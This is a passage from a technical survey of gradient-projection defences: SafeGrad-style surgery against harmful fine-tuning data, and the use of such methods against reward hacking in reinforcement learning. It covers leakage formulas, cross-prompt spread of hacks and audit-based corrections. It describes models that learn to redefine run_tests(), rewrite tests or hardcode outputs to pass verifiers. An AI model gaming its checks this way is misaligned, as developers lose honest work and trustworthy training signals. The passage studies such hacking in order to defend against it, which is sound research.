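| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

At the 25% share, the SafeGrad model classified 93.9% of reviews correctly and the plain model 94.0%.

Part of the explanation is that a small component pointing against safety at every step adds up over a run of about 1,000 steps, while random components mostly cancel. The gradients' relative lengths also matter, because a plain weighted sum makes safety worse only if |cos φ| × ‖u‖ is larger than ρ × ‖s‖. At a cosine of −0.05 and ρ = 1, the safety gradient would have to be less than a twentieth as long as the user gradient. That is plausible early in training, because the gradient of the KL loss starts at zero.

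SST-2 is too easy to reveal much about lost capability. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, SafeGrad reduced average unsafe responses from 33.2% to 3.8% and raised average accuracy from 60.0% to 66.2% across the five shares of harmful data. On SST-2 with other models, unsafe responses fell from 53.1% to 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 45.5% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracy losses of 0.3 points or less. The product of GPU memory and time was nearly four times as high for the full method as for plain fine-tuning.

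### Separating the projection from the safety loss

SafeGrad differs from mixing in safety data in its KL loss as well as its projection. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, plain fine-tuning led to 54.1% unsafe responses and mixing in safety data led to 32.7%. SafeGrad reached 11.7% with the ordinary safety loss and 4.4% with the KL loss. On a simple reading, surgery accounts for 42.4 points of the 49.7-point reduction from plain fine-tuning, and the KL loss for the other 7.3.

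The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% probably overstates the effect of the projection, because SafeGrad also gives safety training roughly ten times as much weight. Adding 100 safety examples to 1,000 user examples makes them about 9% of the data, whereas SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives it the same weight as the user batch. A control would sum the two gradients without the projection, using the same batches and the same loss. Yi and colleagues did not include that control for either loss, so their results don't show how much the projection contributes by itself.

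The choice of loss matters more when trusted data are scarce. With a 10% harmful share and only ten trusted examples, models trained with SafeGrad gave unsafe responses 31.5% of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the KL loss. Mixing in 100 safety examples without projection gave 16.7%, so projection did not make up for a poor estimate of the direction to protect. With 100 trusted examples, the two losses performed similarly at this harmful share.

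Yi and colleagues also plot the cosine similarity after surgery, which the projection formula guarantees to be exactly zero. They present this as proof that the conflict is gone, but the zero applies to the gradient before the optimizer AdamW rescales it, and rescaling can bring back some of the conflict.

### Tests by other groups

SafeGrad has done less well as a baseline in papers that propose rival defences. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) first trained Qwen-3.5-4B on 5,000 safe responses. Their classifier still flagged 35.0% of that model's answers to harmful prompts, so the absolute numbers aren't comparable with those above. After fine-tuning on SST-2 with 25% harmful data, the figure rose to 51.6% with plain fine-tuning and 41.5% with SafeGrad, which means SafeGrad prevented about 60% of the increase. On GSM8K it prevented a little less, and accuracy fell from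 66.0% to 58.8% instead of rising.

In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. Even without harmful examples, 15.1% of responses were unsafe after plain fine-tuning and 13.1% after SafeGrad. When 10% of the training data was harmful, these figures rose to 27.6% and 18.5%. The harmful data therefore added 12.5 percentage points without SafeGrad and 5.4 with it, or 57% less. SafeGrad did better on Gemma2-9B, where it lowered the share of unsafe responses from 27.3% to 9.5%.

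People who propose a new defence have little reason to tune an old one, and Entesari and Fazlyab kept SafeGrad's original settings although their training runs were twice as long. Yi and colleagues, who proposed SafeGrad, had an incentive to tune it well. One of them also co-wrote *Surgery*, so its tests of SafeGrad are unlikely to rest on a misunderstanding of the method. SafeGrad apparently reduces the damage in new setups, but it seems safer to expect it to prevent somewhat more than half of the damage than the 90% or more it prevented in the original experiments.

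Entesari and Fazlyab's own method is also one-sided, but it allows up to 5% of the safety examples to lose more than a fixed amount of log probability relative to the starting model. It corrects a step only if the step would approach that limit too quickly, and it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. *SPARD* (2026) similarly leaves a step alone while the safety loss stays below a threshold. On GSM8K with 25% harmful data, Entesari and Fazlyab's method produced fewer unsafe responses than SafeGrad (40.4% against 46.1%), but its accuracy was only 38.0%. No defence in that comparison combined low harm with high accuracy.

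*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) found that models often become less safe after training on harmless data because of poor choices of learning rate, batch size and similar settings. Better settings may therefore prevent some of the damage without gradient surgery.

### Which gradient to correct

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad to protect safety when the user's data may be unsafe. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the user is honest and that the attack comes after training, through manipulative prompts or by disabling the neurons that matter most for refusals. During fine-tuning, Gao, Quan and colleagues switch off those neurons and train the rest of the network to refuse without them.

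The two gradients conflicted in a large fraction of the training steps on SST-2, even though the user data were harmless. Yi and colleagues had found almost no conflict on harmless data. The results probably differ because SafeGrad's objective only preserves existing behaviour, while NeuronGuard's trains the model to behave in a new way. The definition of safety also matters. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), which uses its own gradient score, also reports safety-degrading gradients on harmless data.

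When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random, removes the part that opposes the other, and adds the two. Gao and colleagues want both objectives to succeed, so they don't always change the same gradient. With Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2, this randomized rule reached 92% accuracy, and the neuron attack succeeded 4% of the time. Projecting both gradients gave 66% accuracy and 22% attack success, and adding them without projection gave 59% and 80%. Gao and colleagues did not test SafeGrad's rule of always protecting safety. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does the opposite of SafeGrad and uses projection to protect the model's general abilities from safety training.

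The size of this advantage is puzzling. Gao and colleagues say they project only one gradient to avoid shrinking the update. But in the two-dimensional example, projecting both gives an update of length 1.43, and projecting only the user gradient gives 1.28. Moreover, for given gradients, the average of the two possible random updates is

½ × [(u′ + s) + (u + s′)] = ½ × [(u + s) + (u′ + s′)]

where s′ is the safety gradient after projection. The right-hand side is the midpoint between the plain sum and the version that projects both. These two alternatives scored 59% and 66% on a task with only two classes, so the average direction can hardly explain 92%. The random choice may reduce overfitting, as Kurin and colleagues suggested for PCGrad, or the weaker variants may have needed different settings.

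For reward hacking, choosing at random which gradient to modify would be a mistake, because half the time it would remove part of the trusted gradient and leave the hack's gradient unchanged.

### Noise in the protected gradient

One-sided surgery depends on an accurate estimate of the protected direction, and a batch of ten examples gives a noisy one. *Careful with that Scalpel* (Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where noise dominates. The batch gradient then points in an essentially random direction, and projecting a vector off a random direction in p dimensions removes, on average, a fraction 1/p of it. With millions of parameters, that is practically nothing, so surgery becomes a plain weighted sum.

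Their method, Bloop, keeps a running average m of the protected gradient and projects the other gradient off m:

m ← (1 − β) × m + β × (latest batch gradient)

With β = 0.01, which Hsieh and colleagues used in most of their Bloop experiments, m mainly reflects the last hundred or so batches. Bloop projects at every step, even when the gradients agree, so it also loses any benefit one objective would have for the other. The one-sided rule that acts only on conflicts is older than both Bloop and SafeGrad. They list it as A-GEM, a 2018 method that projects the same way but doesn't add the protected gradient to the update.

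In one experiment, Bloop trained a small language model on a large general dataset, which was the protected objective, and a small specialized one. With β = 0.9 there was almost no averaging, and training looked much like a weighted sum. With β = 0.001 the average was out of date, and the model did badly on both datasets. Values of 0.1 and 0.01 worked better. PCGrad, which doesn't average, performed about the same as a weighted sum in every experiment. But when one network learned two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, all the methods did equally well.

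Noise also makes conflicts look milder than they are. Suppose each batch gradient consists of a true gradient plus independent noise three times as long. Each measured gradient is then √10 times as long as the true one, so the cosine similarity between two measured gradients is a tenth of its true value. A true cosine of −0.5 would appear as −0.05. If Yi and colleagues measured their cosines on small batches, this could also help explain why such small conflicts went with such large changes in behaviour.

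### From harmful examples to hacks

In the SafeGrad experiments, the harmful and safety gradients are almost certain to conflict, because the harmful examples teach the model to comply with the same kinds of request that the safety examples teach it to refuse. An answer that redefines `run_tests()` has no matching examples that teach the opposite. Developers could replace the safety gradient with the gradient from a set of trusted solutions, but the hack's gradient may be orthogonal to that one or even point partly in the same direction. SafeGrad's rule would then leave the update unchanged, and the model would learn the hack as fast as it would without the rule.

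The KL loss is also hard to transfer to reinforcement learning. Keeping the trained model close to the original is a sensible safety objective because the original already refuses harmful requests. But the original can't yet solve many of the reinforcement learning exercises, so keeping answers close to its own would hinder genuine solutions as well as hacks.

A test for gradient conflict may also fail when harmful examples are rare. A straight line between the first two cosine measurements (0.02 with no harmful data and −0.05 at a 25% share) crosses zero at a share of about 7%. Below that share, the average user gradient doesn't conflict with safety, although individual batches can. This fits the result at the 5% share, where SafeGrad did no better than mixing in safety examples (3.3% against 3.1%). Reinforcement learning typically begins with few hacks or none, so a test on the whole batch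 could miss them while they are becoming common. Testing each prompt separately would be more sensitive but also noisier.

The customer's dataset stays fixed during fine-tuning, whereas a model in reinforcement learning generates its own training data. It can discover hacks that the trusted examples don't cover, and as its behaviour changes, a running average of the protected gradient may become outdated. Entesari and Fazlyab call their fixed safety dataset a limitation even for fine-tuning and suggest scoring the model's own outputs instead. There may also be no single direction to block. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that training restored harmful capabilities in every trial, even when updates were restricted to a tiny, randomly chosen subspace.

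One-sided surgery could still work against hacks if developers had an objective that gets measurably worse when the model hacks, and data that is updated as the model changes. They might get both by checking samples of the model's current answers, but they would have to keep checking throughout training.

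## How hacks and correct answers share the same updates

Removing hacks by projection can also remove genuine learning. The amount lost depends on the angle between the gradient that makes hacks more likely and the one that makes correct answers more likely. If the two are orthogonal, developers can remove the hack gradient without losing any genuine learning. If hacks and genuine solutions depend on overlapping parameter changes, which is called entanglement, removing one damages the other. Some overlap seems likely, because a program that redefines `run_tests()` and an honest program must both be valid code in the expected format.

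### When hacks gain on correct answers

Moya and colleagues, who proved that a training record can't reveal hacks, also showed when hacks crowd out correct answers. They sort answers into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Here p is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks.

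Each group has an average gradient, s_G, s_H or s_N, which is the direction that most quickly raises the log probability of the group as a whole. Training follows the gradient of p, called g here. Accepted answers consist of correct answers and hacks, so

g = p × [(1 − q) × s_G + q × s_H]

The probabilities of the three groups add up to 1, so anything that raises acceptance lowers rejection by the same amount. This gives a second expression for the same vector:

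g = −(1 − p) × s_N

Hacks gain on correct answers when a step along g raises their log probability more, which means that (s_H − s_G) · g is positive. To see what this depends on, multiply the first expression by 1 − p and the second by p, then add them. The left-hand sides add up to g, and the result is

g = p(1 − p) × [(1 − q) × s_G + q × s_H − s_N]

Inserting this into (s_H − s_G) · g and rearranging gives the rate at which the log odds of a hack against a correct answer change:

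p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The factor p(1 − p) is positive, so the hacked share grows exactly when the sum in the square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. The vector s_G − s_N is the direction that favors correct answers over rejected ones. Leakage is positive if moving in that direction favors hacks even more than correct answers, and negative if it favors hacks less.

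The other term, hack bias, exists because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. It is never negative. If the group gradients stay the same, it grows with that share, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

Correct answers can become more common even as the hacked share q grows. Their probability is p(1 − q), where p is the probability of acceptance, so it rises if p grows fast enough. It falls when p times the growth rate of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth rate of p.

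### Two illustrative calculations

Suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, so 40% of answers are correct, 10% are hacks and 50% are rejected. Let s_G = (1, 0). These numbers only illustrate the formula, since real gradients have millions or billions of coordinates. Given s_H, the two expressions for g determine s_N.

| | Orthogonal hack | Overlapping hack |
|---|---|---|
| s_H | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| s_N | (−0.8, −0.2) | (−1.1, −0.2) |
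| Leakage | −1.6 | 1.25 |
| Hack bias | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Sum | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| Cosine similarity of s_G and s_H | 0 | 0.83 |

The orthogonal hack's log probability still rises, but at a rate of 0.1 compared with 0.4 for correct answers, so the hacked share shrinks. With the same s_G and s_H, that share would grow if hacks made up more than half of the accepted answers.

However rare the overlapping hack is, it becomes more likely relative to correct answers, because a step along s_G raises its log probability 1.5 times as fast as theirs. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is strongly positive, so neither PCGrad nor SafeGrad would detect a conflict.

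Perfect labels would not solve this problem immediately. Suppose the developers could withhold the reward from every hack, so that training maximized only the probability of correct answers. The gradient would then be 0.4 × s_G = (0.4, 0). Moving along this gradient raises the log probability of correct answers at a rate of 0.4 and that of hacks at a rate of 0.6, so the ratio of hacks to correct answers would still rise for a while.

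### What it costs to remove the hack direction

Developers could remove the hack direction anyway. In the overlapping case, the reward gradient g is (0.55, 0.1). Projecting it off s_H gives about (0.123, −0.185), and to a first approximation a step along this vector no longer makes hacks more likely. But the log probability of correct answers now rises at a rate of 0.123 instead of 0.55, a drop of about 78%. In the orthogonal case, the same projection turns (0.4, 0.1) into (0.4, 0), and the log probability of correct answers still rises at a rate of 0.4.

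The 78% loss has two sources. First, projecting out the hack gradient leaves a solution gradient with 1 − c² of its own effect, where c is the cosine similarity between the two gradients. Here c is 0.83, so the solution gradient keeps 31% of its effect. Second, reinforcing these hacks also happened to help correct answers, which contributed 0.15 of the original 0.55, and projection removes that benefit too.

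Because c is squared, removing a hack gradient weakens the solution gradient by the same amount whether the two partly agree or conflict equally strongly. A learning rate 4.5 times as high would restore the original pace in the example, but the larger steps would increase the second-order errors of projection.

A less drastic option is to remove only the component of g along s_H − s_G. The resulting update, (0.4, −0.2), raises the log probabilities of hacks and correct answers at the same rate, 0.4. For correct answers, that is 73% of the original rate. The hacked share stops growing, though hacks still become more common in absolute terms. This requires good estimates of both gradients, and s_H is especially hard to estimate while hacks are rare.

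### The formula in small experiments

Moya and colleagues tested their analysis on contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems. They used eight prompts with 48 possible answers each, so they could compute every probability exactly. In one experiment, all runs started with p = 2/3, q = 0.3 and a hack bias of 1.2. The runs differed only in the features of the rejected answers, which set the initial leakage to 1, −1 or −3.

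With a leakage of 1, correctness rose briefly and then fell. With a leakage of −1, correctness rose for some time and then fell while acceptance kept rising. With a leakage of −3, correctness and acceptance both rose throughout. A developer who knew only the starting acceptance and the starting hacked share could not have told these runs apart.

The next experiment used a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, but the verifier checked only the last two of the 12 digits in the answer. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and an error elsewhere, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers.

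They then ran 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five runs, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share of accepted answers went from 56.2% to 97.8%, and every run showed the same pattern. A second set of runs, which began from a different mixture, ended with 98.8% acceptance and 0.5% correctness. (Checking a sample of the accepted answers and correcting the updates accordingly reversed the outcome.)

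The run shows how completely hacks can displace a skill that the model at least partly has. It is a weaker test of the formula because Moya and colleagues report only these outcomes for the language model, not the leakage or hack bias. The setup also favored hacking because the researchers had demonstrated the hack, the hint made it easy, and most accepted answers were hacks from the start.

The formula suggests why training wouldn't recover by itself. The value of p(1 − p) falls from 0.21 at the initial acceptance to 0.006 at the final one, so even if the sum in the brackets turned negative, an exact gradient step would barely change the balance.

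### Sharing parameters across prompts

Training averages the group gradients over all prompts, and hacks on one prompt can affect hacks on another. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies this interaction to explain why some researchers find that reinforcement learning only preserves the errors of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), while others find that it amplifies them.

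The analysis starts from an idealized form of training that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its base probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. All accepted answers have the same reward, so they get the same multiplier.

Suppose a model gives 40% correct answers, 10% hacks and 50% rejected answers, and the multiplier is 4. The result is 64% correct answers, 16% hacks and 20% rejected answers. Acceptance rises from 50% to 80%, but in this ideal case the share of hacks among accepted answers stays at one in five.

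In real training, gradient steps change parameters that all prompts share. To isolate the effect of sharing, Li and colleagues built a task small enough to track every answer's probability. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply two digits between 2 and 9, which gave 64 prompts, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. On each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer.

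Universality, or u, is the fraction of prompts that accept the same wrong answer. At u = 1/64, every prompt has its own hack, and at u = 1, one wrong answer works on every prompt. Changing u doesn't change the verifier's error rate, because each prompt always accepts one wrong answer. The hack fraction measures hacking and is q computed for each prompt, then averaged.

When prompts share parameters, each prompt that accepts a wrong answer makes it more likely on the others too, and each prompt that rejects it makes it less likely. The strength of each push depends on how often the model gives that answer there and how well the gradients align. Under simplifying assumptions, including the same pass rate on every prompt, the combined push is proportional to

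u_eff − p

where p is the pass rate and u_eff is an effective version of universality. It is the share of the model's probability of giving the wrong answer that falls on prompts that accept it, weighted by the alignment of the gradients. If the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every prompt and the gradients align equally well, u_eff equals u.

Suppose 48 of the 64 prompts accept a wrong answer, so u_eff is 0.75 under these equal conditions. At a pass rate of 0.5, each accepting prompt pushes the hack up with weight 0.5, and each of the 16 rejecting prompts pushes it down with weight 0.5. The total is 24 − 8 = 16 in favor of the hack. At a pass rate of 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the total is 4.8 − 14.4 = −9.6. The same hack can therefore spread early in training and decline later.

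### Suppression and amplification

The base model answered 44% of the multiplication problems correctly and had a hack fraction of about 0.13. The table gives the average change in the hack fraction over ten runs of reinforcement learning.

| Training method | Each prompt has its own hack (u = 1/64) | One hack works everywhere (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
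| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.10 | +0.66 |
| Plain gradient descent | −0.08 | +0.87 |

Sharing suppressed the hacks that worked on few prompts and usually amplified those that worked on most. The effect switched from suppression to amplification at u = 0.27 with sampled GRPO and at u = 0.07 with plain gradient descent. With plain gradient descent, accuracy ended at zero when u = 1.

The crossing points are uncertain and depend on the training setup. In the first row of the table, the average at u = 1 is within the margin of error of zero, and the ten runs ended with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56. At the two highest learning rates with Adam, even hacks that worked on a single prompt became more common. The upward trend with universality was more reliable. It appeared in 10 of 11 combinations of method and learning rate, and training diverged in the other.

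Li and colleagues confirmed that sharing was responsible by giving each prompt its own copy of the network. The hack fraction then hardly depended on universality. At u = 1, the hack fraction fell by 0.09, and the copies reached 96% accuracy, compared with 84% for the shared network at the learning rate the researchers selected.

Another experiment isolated the effect of the verifier's errors from that of the model's habits. The researchers trained one base model to give the same wrong answer occasionally on every prompt, then varied only the prompts on which the verifier accepted it. Further training suppressed the answer whenever the verifier rejected it on at least half of the prompts, and amplified it at the higher learning rate when the verifier accepted it on all of them. In the main experiment, by contrast, the base model had learned each hack mostly on prompts where the verifier accepted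 it, so u_eff was well above u and the prompts where the verifier rejected it had less influence.

The expression u_eff − p captures only part of how other prompts affect the balance between hacks and correct answers. Its sign matched that of the exact effect in 93% of averaged measurements, but for only 70% of individual prompts. The part it leaves out was typically almost as large as the whole effect.

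These results fit the leakage term of Moya and colleagues. If a wrong answer is rejected on most prompts, it appears more often in the rejected group than among the hacks, so s_H and s_N tend to point the same way. This makes leakage more negative, which limits hacking. A wrong answer that is accepted on every prompt never appears in the rejected group, so leakage doesn't limit hacking in this way.

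### A penalty for leaving the base model

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model, partly to prevent hacking. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the penalty could instead preserve hacking. Without a penalty, training at u = 1/64 lowered the hack fraction by 0.10 and reached an accuracy of 0.978. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the hack fraction stayed at its original level and accuracy was only 0.821.

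The penalty preserves the base model's mixture of hacks and correct answers, even when ordinary training would have improved it. The penalty makes more sense when ordinary training would amplify the hacks, but a developer usually won't know in advance whether it would.

Repairing the verifier can help more if the repair targets the right errors. Li and colleagues gave a model two kinds of hack, one that worked on all 64 prompts and another that was different for each prompt. Removing either kind fixed exactly 64 errors. At the selected learning rate, accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the universal hack and 90.9% when they removed the individual ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points, about 32 of which seem to come from sharing. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case and did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

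The most relevant measurement for gradient surgery is how similar the gradients are across prompts. At u = 1, the hack's gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between prompts, compared with 0.03 for correct answers. Averaging over many prompts would therefore strengthen the hack's direction relative to the directions of individual correct answers, so the hacks that training amplifies most may also be the easiest to isolate.

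It's unclear whether this holds for large models. The products in a multiplication table have little in common, at least for a tiny network that can memorize them, whereas programs without hacks share a lot of syntax and technique. Li and colleagues also planted the hacks in the base model, and each hack was one fixed string. They present their explanation of the conflicting literature as a hypothesis.

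### Signs of overlap in language models

A larger set of coding experiments suggests that hacks spread across prompts in language models too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 GRPO runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The paper then fits a simulator that tracks the probability of correct answers, hacks and other answers on each prompt, including a term that estimates how much reinforcing a hack on one prompt increases hacking on the others.

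Some prompts had a much stronger estimated effect than others. In the highest-ranked example, from a grid-coloring problem, the model's program returned stored results for three grid sizes and zero for all others. Such hardcoding was rare at first but eventually dominated training. Models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach a 50% hack rate sooner.

For new training setups, the simulator predicted the median number of steps to that point with a relative error of 11.3%. This supports the general picture, but the estimates describe behaviour and don't directly measure the angle between gradients. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that what a model learns about hacking in one environment sometimes carries over to other types of hacking in other environments.

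In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) looked for hacking in a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. They let two small models rewrite the tests for programming problems. One of them, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking 99.9% of the time when it could access the tests, and solved only 1.2% of problems when it couldn't. The same model trained without the loophole solved 15.2%.

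The researchers also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner successful hacking took over. This agrees with Moya and colleagues' formula, in which the hack bias grows with the share of hacks among the reinforced answers.

Wu and Tang derived a direction for taking shortcuts by comparing activations on pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. A score based on this direction ranked a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen other answer 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97), where chance is 50%. For directions representing wordiness, formality and code style, the figure was between 51% and 57%.

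Wu and Tang then projected the shortcut direction out of the activations while the model generated its training answers. In an environment without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 12.6% of problems with the projection instead of 15.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B solved 6.6% instead of 6.8%. Wu and Tang consider these differences to be within sampling error, so the projection may have had no effect, or it may have lowered Phi-4-mini's solve rate by a sixth. With the loophole open, Phi-4-mini still hacked 72.3% of the time despite the projection. Removing the direction from the activations did fairly little harm to task performance here, but it didn't stop the model from learning to hack in another way through changes to its parameters.

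*Breaking Bad* (2026) gives a more favorable result for steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the activations of a trained model. Subtracting a direction associated with a task going badly reduced hacking, with little change on tests of general ability. The model also solved a solvable version of one task in 20 of 20 attempts. This doesn't guarantee that a correction during training would do as little harm to the model's abilities, because a trained model has already acquired the skills that steering leaves alone.

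Differences in weights are closer to what gradient surgery changes. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming with verifiers of varying strictness. The loose verifiers ran only small tests, which a slow brute-force program could pass. The researchers subtracted the weights of a model trained with a strict verifier from those of a model trained with a loose one, then moved the strict model further from the loose one along this difference.

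The resulting models wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory. On hard problems, however, they wrote more incorrect programs, and the share of problems solved hardly changed over a wide range of changes to the model. More extreme changes produced unusable output. The trade-off depended on how difficult the problems were relative to the model's ability. It appeared only on hard problems for the larger model, but also on medium problems for the smaller one.

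Some of this apparent entanglement probably comes from the task itself. Efficient algorithms are harder to get right, so a model that attempts them more often will make more mistakes even if its parameters separate the two habits perfectly. A slow program is also a milder failure than one that rewrites its tests. When given 100 times as much running time, 16% to 40% of the programs that had exceeded their time limits passed every test.

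Rewarding hacks can improve honest performance. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested models on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, and then on the original tasks with the contradictions fixed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded hacking improved results on the original LiveCodeBench tasks but worsened them on SWE-bench. The LiveCodeBench improvement resembles the overlapping example above, where 0.15 of the gain in correct answers came from reinforcing hacks, but it could also have come from the honest answers in the same training runs.

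Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence about shared updates. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible tests and how well they actually met the specification, but even the strongest had a gap. Greater skill evidently doesn't have to bring more hacking, though these models also differ in many other ways.

Some evidence suggests that hacking also moves a model in directions that genuine learning doesn't. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of the parameter updates in mathematical reasoning experiments changed far more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. If part of the hack gradient lies outside the directions of clean training, developers could remove that part with little harm to genuine learning,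 even when the rest overlaps with the gradient from genuine solutions.

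## Correcting updates with a sample of audited answers

Developers have to estimate the hack gradient before they can remove it, but the training record doesn't show which accepted answers are hacks. Moya and colleagues, who proved this, propose auditing some of the accepted answers, which means checking them for correctness, and using the results to build a projected correction. The correction removed most of the hacking in their language model, but so did a version without the projection. When another group tried the method on a larger model, the projection made hacking worse.

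### Two accounts of the same training run

As the first section explained, the training record would look the same if hacks and correct answers swapped roles. Let account A be any labeling of the accepted answers as correct or hacks, and let account B swap those labels. Two runs with the same starting model and random choices, one under each account, draw the same first answer, get the same verdict and make the same update. The same holds at every later step, so no correction computed from the record can be right under both accounts.

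The theorems assume that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and that training uses no information about correctness except the verdicts. The second assumption makes little difference here, because allowing the verifier to reject correct answers only adds possible accounts, and A and B are still among them.

The record is the same under both accounts, so a cosine similarity computed from it adds no information about which answers are correct. Suppose the gradients of the accepted answers fall into two clusters with a cosine of −0.3 between them. Training on the two clusters evidently changes the model in different ways, but the cosine is −0.3 whichever cluster contains the hacks.

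Moya and colleagues illustrate this with gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues' method of penalizing large reward gradients. They applied it to a bandit problem with two groups of accepted answers and checked how often it reduced hacks without reducing correct answers. With no penalty, the update always met this standard if the second group was correct and never if the first was. With the strongest penalty, it met the standard less than a quarter of the time if the first group was correct and never if the second was. Tuning the penalty changed which account the method suited, and the record contains no evidence of which account is true.

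### What an outside assumption can add

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved an older theorem with the same structure, for agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. Without some assumption about the errors, every learner's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half that of the worst possible learner. Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell from the rewards alone whether the false reward is the one for being in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

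Heuristics can still work, because a true assumption about the task rules out some of the accounts. For example, if hacks are simpler than genuine solutions, a method that suppresses simple answers will suppress hacks. The same method would suppress correct answers on a task where those are the simple ones.

To correct an update, developers need some idea of what the hacks look like, as well as knowing that they are rare. Suppose the accepted answers fall into ten equally likely groups, and exactly one group consists of hacks. This rules out the swapped account, in which nine groups would be hacks. But if any of the ten could be the hacks, a correction guaranteed to make the hacks less likely would have to make all ten groups less likely, including the nine correct ones.

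Assumptions about the verifier's errors can be more powerful. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors and find that random errors mostly slow learning. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the average learning signal shrinks by the factor

1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

Flipping 40% of all verdicts at random scales the expected update by 0.2, so it still points the right way. In one experiment, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors, unlike random ones. When a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

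*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead assumes that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Maximizing the proxy minus a regularization term then gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in true reward. All these guarantees depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the training record.

Audits provide direct information about correctness. Each one rules out every account that disagrees with its result.

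### How projected audit correction works

At each step, the model writes answers and the verifier scores them as usual. The correction then takes four steps:

1. Audit each accepted answer with a known probability ρ. The audit shows whether the answer is correct.
2. Estimate the hack gradient h, the direction that most quickly raises the probability of a hack. To do so, add up the gradients of the audited hacks, divide each by ρ, and divide the total by the number of answers the model wrote. An audit rate of 25% finds only a quarter of the hacks on average, so each one counts four times.
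3. Estimate the reward gradient g, the direction that most quickly raises the probability of acceptance. This needs only the verdicts. Because every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, g − h is the gradient for correct answers and needs no separate estimate.
4. Project the hack gradient off the reward gradient and subtract the result from the update:

h′ = h − [(g · h) / ‖g‖²] × g

update = g − λ × h′

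Here λ sets the strength of the correction. The hack direction is projected off the reward gradient g to give h′, the reverse of the projection in the previous section. Since h′ is orthogonal to g, the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance rises, to a first approximation. Any probability that the correction removes from hacks therefore goes to correct answers.

With exact gradients, the probability of hacks changes at the rate

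g · h − λ × ‖h′‖²

It falls only if λ exceeds (g · h) / ‖h′‖². In the two calculations of the previous section, 40% of answers were correct and 10% were hacks. For the orthogonal hack, h = (0, 0.1) and g = (0.4, 0.1), so λ must exceed 1.06. For the overlapping hack, h = (0.15, 0.1) and g = (0.55, 0.1), so λ must exceed 18.

At λ = 20, the update for the overlapping hack is about (0.81, −1.31). The probability of hacks falls at a rate of 0.01 instead of rising at 0.09, and the probability of correct answers rises at 0.32 instead of 0.22. To first order, the entanglement causes no loss of capability. But the update is 2.7 times as long as the original, so curvature is more likely to make the first-order calculation inaccurate.

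The projection leaves nothing when h is parallel to g. No update that preserves the growth of acceptance can then affect hacks. This happens if hacks and correct answers have parallel gradients, or if the model has stopped giving correct answers, because g then consists entirely of h.

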